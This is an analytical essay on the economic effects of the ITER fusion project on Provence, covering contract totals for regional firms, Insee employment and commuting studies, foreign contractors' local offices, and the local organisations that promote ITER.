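According to the latest total, French firms had won about 61% of the contracts from the ITER Organization and F4E, worth €6.2 billion, and three quarters of that had gone to PACA. The total excludes subcontracts from foreign firms. Fabrice Raynal gave these figures in an interview printed with L'Usine Nouvelle's *Iter, la fusion en partage* (2025). He directs Agence ITER France, the CEA agency that manages France's commitments as host.

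Provence Promotion, which attracts businesses to the Aix-Marseille area, gave an earlier total, for April 2012, in *First Results From the ITER Project* (2012). The ITER Organization published another in April 2014, and a presentation on lacademie.tv has one for September 2017. The next is in a brochure from about 2019 by Welcome Around ITER, a network that helps ITER's contractors settle in the region.

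| Date | French firms | Firms in PACA | PACA's share of the French total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | €828 million | €490 million | 59% |
| April 2014 | – | over €1.4 billion | – |
| September 2017 | €3.2 billion | €1.6 billion | 50% |
| About 2019 | over €3.2 billion | €2.3 billion | about 70% |
| Mid-2025 | €6.2 billion | about €4.65 billion | 75% |

These totals cannot all use the same definition of a regional firm. The French total rose by €3.0 billion from September 2017 to mid-2025. If the regional total had started at €1.6 billion, it would have risen by slightly more than that, which would require firms in PACA to have won every French contract for eight years. The figure of €2.3 billion fits the latest total much better. One count may use the location of a company's head office and another the address of the branch that signed the contract.

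The Aix-Marseille authority claimed that French firms had won 78% of ITER contracts. It may have mistaken the region's share of French contracts, which was three quarters in Raynal's figures, for France's share of all contracts.

Provence Promotion argued in 2012 that ITER's benefits "more than offset" the €467 million that local governments contributed, because regional firms had already won €490 million in contracts. But that contract money went to the firms, not to the councils that had contributed. To recover €467 million from today's contract total of €4.65 billion, the councils would need ten cents in extra tax revenue from each euro of contracts.

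The region also keeps only part of a contract's value. In its forecast for CERN's next collider, WIFO estimated a tunnelling firm's own value added at about a quarter of the contract price. At that rate, ITER's regional contractors would have added about €1.2 billion of value themselves. Their local suppliers would have added more, but no public study traces ITER's orders through the region's supply chains.

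Firms in the rural department of Alpes-de-Haute-Provence won less per inhabitant than firms in the region as a whole. By April 2014 they had won just over €30 million in contracts, or €186 per inhabitant, according to the ITER Organization. PACA has about 5 million people, so the regional average was around €280. The department had pledged €10 million, or €62 per inhabitant, so its firms had won three times its contribution, the same ratio as for the whole region. No later figure for the department appears to be public.

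Alpes-de-Haute-Provence gained more from ITER than its contracts show. Manosque, its largest town, is within half an hour of ITER and has the international school. An ITER engineer who lives there brings money into the department even if a company from Marseille or Paris holds the contract.

### The Insee study of jobs near the site

Private employment near the ITER site grew by 2.3% a year between 2004 and 2014, against an average of 0.8% in five comparison areas, according to *Territoire à 30 minutes autour d'Iter* (Adaoust and Belle, 2017). The study was produced by Insee, the French statistics office, and the state's regional employment directorate. ITER's magazine reported the figures in 2017 and attributed the growth partly to ITER, but it gave 0.8% as the rate around Sophia-Antipolis, a technology park near Nice, which is only one of the five areas.

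Adaoust and Belle studied 36 communes within a 30-minute drive of ITER. Together these communes had 46,700 jobs in 2013. Adaoust and Belle compared them with the five groupings of communes outside the Paris region that had 65,000 to 180,000 inhabitants and at least 6% of their jobs in design and research. The five were Sophia-Antipolis, Sicoval near Toulouse, Grésivaudan near Grenoble, Gard Rhodanien and Montbéliard.

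The growth rates cover employees of private firms outside farming. They exclude temporary agency workers, and probably the ITER Organization's own staff.

| Period | Near ITER | Average of the five areas |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–08 | 2.7% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 2008–14 | 2.0% a year | −0.1% a year |
| 2004–14 | 2.3% a year | 0.8% a year |

Montbéliard accounts for most of the difference over the whole decade. Industry provides 60% of its jobs, half of them at the carmaker Peugeot Citroën, and its private employment fell by 2.0% a year. In the other four areas employment grew by 1.8% a year, not far below the rate near ITER.

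The area around ITER gained 4,700 private jobs between 2004 and 2014. If it had grown at the average rate of all five comparison areas, it would have gained about 3,200 fewer. Without Montbéliard in the comparison, the difference shrinks to about 1,100.

A better test compares the area's lead in growth before and after construction began. Before 2008 the area grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the comparison areas, and afterwards 2.1 points faster. If the lead had stayed at 0.7 points, the area would have had about 1,800 fewer private jobs by 2014. The 2008 financial crisis makes this result less reliable, because a comparison area with car factories, for example, would have fallen behind after 2008 even without ITER.

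Adaoust and Belle found that the small share of industry near ITER explained only a little of the area's resilience, and that growth slowed sharply in every comparison area, not just in Montbéliard. They linked the strength of local business services to growing activity at ITER, but did not estimate how many jobs the project had created.

A comparison with Sophia-Antipolis alone could not support the magazine's claim. Insee (2015) found that employment there grew by only 0.5% a year between 2006 and 2011, so almost any healthy area would have compared well with it. With only one comparison area, a laboratory closure near Nice could widen the gap in job growth and be mistaken for a benefit of ITER.

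The types of jobs give some further evidence. Between 2008 and 2014 the area gained 2,600 private jobs:

- Business services added 1,300. Growth in consulting, engineering and research rose from 4.5% a year before 2008 to 7.6% afterwards, which is what one would expect from ITER.
- Shops, hotels and restaurants added 700. Some of these jobs probably depended on ITER's staff and contractors.
- Makers of perfume and toiletries added 400. The cosmetics company L'Occitane is based in Manosque, and its growth had nothing to do with fusion.
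- Construction lost 500, a faster decline than in the comparison areas.

The loss of construction jobs is surprising in an area next to one of Europe's largest building sites. Many of ITER's builders probably worked for companies based elsewhere, whose jobs the figures count at the company's home address, or for temporary agencies, which the figures leave out. Work on the site was also still limited. In April 2014, the ITER Organization did not expect the workforce there to reach 1,000 until 2015.

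The site has since grown well beyond that. A slide in Agence ITER France's *Plénière d'ouverture* (2026) puts contractors' staff at 2,500 to 3,000, from about 550 companies, alongside roughly 1,250 employees of the ITER Organization. The Insee study is therefore of little use for estimating ITER's effect at its height, and nobody appears to have published an update using the same method.

ITER's supporters gave higher figures. In 2012, Provence Promotion, citing the ITER Organization, reported that construction had already generated nearly 3,000 jobs, including jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by employees' spending. That is more than all the private jobs the area gained from 2008 to 2014, including those in the perfume industry. The two figures could both be right only if many of the 3,000 jobs were outside the area, were temporary or would have existed without ITER.

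### Population, housing and incomes

ITER did not cause a population boom. *Territoire à 30 minutes autour d'Iter*, a companion study by Lassagne and Loose (2017), found that the population of the 36 communes had grown by 1.0% a year since 2008, three times the regional rate. But it had grown faster before construction began, by about 2% a year on average between 1962 and 2008.

Most newcomers seem to have moved to the area for its houses. About 71% of homes there are houses, compared with 42% in the region, and almost a quarter of the households arriving from the rest of the Aix-Marseille area went from renting to owning. Half of the working people who moved in kept jobs outside the area. Earlier Insee research on the Manosque area also found that commuting reflected the pull of Marseille and Aix-en-Provence as well as Cadarache, the CEA research centre next to ITER.

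The change in commuting is better evidence of an ITER effect. In 2013, 12,200 people travelled into the area for work, about 1,900 (18%) more than in 2008. The number travelling out rose by only 3%. Commuting from Manosque and Pertuis to Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, where ITER is located, grew particularly fast. The number of jobs per 100 employed residents rose from 87 to 90 in the area but fell in the comparison areas.

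Commuting also spreads ITER's benefits. Someone who works at the site but lives in Aix-en-Provence spends most of their pay outside the 30-minute zone, though still within PACA.

The median disposable income near ITER, adjusted for household size, was €1,680 a month in 2013, €60 above the regional median but €100 below that of the comparison areas. Unemployment was higher than in those areas and more often long-term. Lassagne and Loose did not measure how incomes or house prices changed after ITER arrived, so their results do not show whether wages rose for local engineers or rents rose for everyone else. Social housing made up only 7% of main homes, half the share in the comparison areas, so poorer households would have had little protection if rents rose.

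### What Provence would have had without ITER

Provence would have had a large nuclear research centre even without ITER. The CEA employs about 2,500 people at Cadarache, and research's share of local jobs was already ten times the national average. The CEA also has its own fusion machine, West, at an institute with about 200 staff. Because ITER joined an existing cluster, it is hard to tell how many engineering firms came for ITER and how many would have come for the CEA.

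Some of the jobs gained near the site had moved from elsewhere in Provence. Firms that moved into the 36 communes brought a net 900 jobs between 2004 and 2014. Three quarters of these came from other parts of the Aix-Marseille metropolitan area, and only a fifth, about 180, came from outside PACA and were therefore a gain for the region as a whole.

How far ITER draws workers from other employers depends on the labour market. When local builders were cutting jobs after 2008, a contractor at ITER could hire people who would otherwise have been unemployed. That is less likely now. Gomet reported that the region's nuclear industry needed 12,500 recruits, and Belpomo, who heads ITER's buildings programme, warned suppliers in July 2026 that skilled workers would become still harder to find. Région Sud's *La filière nucléaire en Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur* (2024) lists the CEA, the power company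 EDF in Marseille and the Tricastin nuclear site among the industry's main employers in the region. A welder who starts at ITER today may well have left one of these employers or their contractors.

The higher wages needed to attract that welder would benefit the welder but raise other employers' costs. The local governments could also have spent their €467 million on something else, although at least part of it paid for roads and a school that residents use.

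### Who counts as a local firm?

Many foreign companies have opened offices near ITER to carry out their contracts. Ansaldo Nucleare, one of the Italian makers of the vacuum vessel, opened one in Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in 2019. By 2023 it had 30 staff there, out of more than 400 in its nuclear teams, according to Provence Promotion's *ITER provides Ansaldo Nucleare the opportunity to develop its operations in France* (2023).

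The Italian defence and aerospace group Leonardo acquired its local business by buying Vitrociset, which had worked near ITER since 2016. According to Provence Promotion's *Leonardo joue un rôle clé dans le projet de fusion nucléaire ITER*, the team grew from about 20 to 30 people and moved to Aix-en-Provence. The team was recruiting for seven more posts and had framework contracts until 2026.

Together the two Italian companies had about 60 skilled employees in Provence, a small number given that Italian firms have won more than €1.2 billion from ITER. Most of the engineering and manufacturing remained in Italy.

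How such branches are counted can greatly change the regional total. Suppose an Italian company's office in Provence signs a €50 million contract and employs 30 people on it for five years, at €80,000 each a year. Its local payroll is €12 million, or 24% of the contract price. Counting by address credits Provence with the full €50 million, while counting by ownership credits it with nothing. The true local return is the €12 million plus the office's purchases from nearby firms and any profit it reinvests in the region.

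The same applies to French companies from outside the region. Mecanuc, which equips ITER's buildings with pipes, cables and ventilation, belongs to the national group Equans France. Foselev, whose workers correct welds and operate the main lifting crane, is a local company, according to L'Usine Nouvelle. A euro paid to Foselev probably leaves more profit in Provence than a euro paid to Mecanuc, though site workers' wages may be much the same.

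Posted workers also make the local effect harder to estimate. A foreign employer sends them to the site temporarily and keeps them on its own payroll, so they rent rooms and eat in Provence but may send much of their pay home. There appears to be no public breakdown of how many of the contractors' 2,500 to 3,000 workers are posted and how many live in the region permanently. A breakdown would be more useful than another total of contracts, and Agence ITER France could probably obtain one, since it handles regulations on foreign workers for the Welcome Around ITER network.

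### The organisations behind ITER in Provence

Public bodies do most of the organising in ITER's host constituency. Agence ITER France has about 20 staff, who collect France's payments, manage the route for oversized components and help newcomers settle. It also houses the ITER Industrial Committee, a network of 300 companies in France that watches for tenders and organises the ITER Business Forum.

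| Organisation | What it does for ITER or its suppliers |
|---|---|
| Agence ITER France | Carries out France's commitments as host and promotes local economic development |
| ITER Industrial Committee | Alerts member companies to tenders and arranges partnerships |
| Welcome Around ITER | Helps contractors find premises, staff and local subcontractors |
| Chambers of commerce | Run supplier meetings and advise small firms |
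| Provence Promotion | Helps outside companies settle in the Aix-Marseille area |
| risingSUD | Does the same for the whole region |
| Métropole Aix-Marseille-Provence | Subsidises the ITER Business Forum |

These organisations overlap heavily. Welcome Around ITER, which dates from 2013 (Welcome Around ITER, 2017), brings together Agence ITER France, the Industrial Committee, the chambers, risingSUD, the national employment agency and the French state. The Aix-Marseille authority paid its subsidy for the 2025 forum to the CEA, the parent of Agence ITER France.

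This arrangement solves the problem Olson identified, in which each firm hopes that others will pay for the lobbying. Taxpayers bear much of the cost instead, and a small engineering firm can benefit from the network without organising anything. As a result, public officials rather than the firms decide what the constituency asks for in public.

### Continued funding

Local leaders have given ITER general support since its latest delays and cost increases, but have made few specific demands. Research is now scheduled to start in 2035, and F4E has raised its cost estimate for Europe's part of the project. According to Gomet, representatives of local governments and business bodies restated their commitment at the business forum in April 2025 and welcomed ITER as a model of international cooperation.

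Some politicians also have direct access to the national government. In 2014 Gilbert Sauvan, who led the council of Alpes-de-Haute-Provence and sat in the National Assembly, told the ITER Organization that France had an "information deficit" about the project and promised to work on it. This comes close to lobbying for ITER's survival, though Sauvan did not ask for a specific sum.

Delays are also less costly for Provence than for ITER's other funders. When construction takes longer, contractors stay longer and their staff keep paying rent, while the local governments' pledges remain fixed. The region therefore has little reason to object to delays as long as the project continues.

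About 50 Greens protested at the opening of ITER's headquarters in January 2013. La Provence (2013) reported that Sébastien Barles, a Marseille city councillor, asked the government for a moratorium and called the economic returns to the region rather weak. Regional firms have won several billion euros in contracts since then, so his criticism would be harder to defend today, at least as it applies to contracts.

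### More local contracts

Nearly all these organisations are mainly interested in local contracts. Métropole Aix-Marseille-Provence justified its €30,000 subsidy for the 2025 forum, about 3.4% of the cost, by arguing that foreign companies with ITER contracts were looking for trusted partners nearby. It hoped for lasting business "for ITER and beyond ITER". Agence ITER France and the chambers of commerce have held supplier meetings at Cadarache with the same aim, one of which drew more than 300 people in 2023, according to Agence ITER France (2023).

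Small companies have had particular trouble winning ITER contracts. Gomet wrote before the 2025 forum that ITER's tenders were often reserved for large operators, and that smaller firms could hope to join consortia. Eve-Mary Ries, who heads the Industrial Committee, acknowledged that small companies had often found it hard to connect with ITER but believed this was no longer the case. The forum attracted 630 companies, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Business Forum in Marseille* (2025), and the 90 contracts ITER had signed since January averaged €2 million. Many regional firms could handle a contract of that size, but a few large contracts and many small ones could produce the same average.

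The organisations ask for information and introductions, and none appears to have publicly demanded that ITER reserve contracts for local firms. EU procurement rules would make such a demand futile for F4E's purchases. The organisations also do not protect local firms from outsiders. Provence Promotion gave the Italian companies Ansaldo Nucleare and Leonardo an award for investing in the area, although a French competitor might not have welcomed them. The agency's task is to bring jobs to Aix-Marseille, and the employer's nationality matters little for that.

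The next contracts should suit companies with staff near the site. Belpomo told suppliers that ITER would need outside technicians and operators to work shifts during start-up tests, and would also need a major overhaul of its cooling machinery in 2027 and 2028. Maintenance of special equipment is an exception, because the ITER Organization prefers the original manufacturers to do it.

Local bodies are also preparing for work that doesn't depend on ITER. *Fusion meets Innovation* (2025), an invitation from the regional agency risingSUD to a meeting during the forum, promotes small nuclear reactors and the maintenance of France's existing reactors alongside fusion. Ansaldo Nucleare hopes to expand from its Provence office into small reactors and the construction of next-generation reactors. Such work would reduce local firms' losses if ITER's budget shrank.

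### A say in decisions

There is no public record of any of these organisations asking for a vote in ITER's decisions, a senior post or influence over its research programme. They were most closely involved in planning the surrounding area. In an ITER Organization publication from around 2011, Hugues Parant, the state's prefect for the region, described a joint effort to set priorities for developing the Durance valley. Planning the roads, housing and land around the site is ordinary local government work and gives no control over the reactor.

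Residents had little influence even over ITER's arrival. The CPDP was holding its public meetings in February 2006, eight months after ITER's members chose Cadarache. In Geneva, by contrast, campaigners want a popular vote before CERN can build its next collider. There is no record of ITER's supporters or suppliers in Provence campaigning for a vote, which could only put at risk work they already have.
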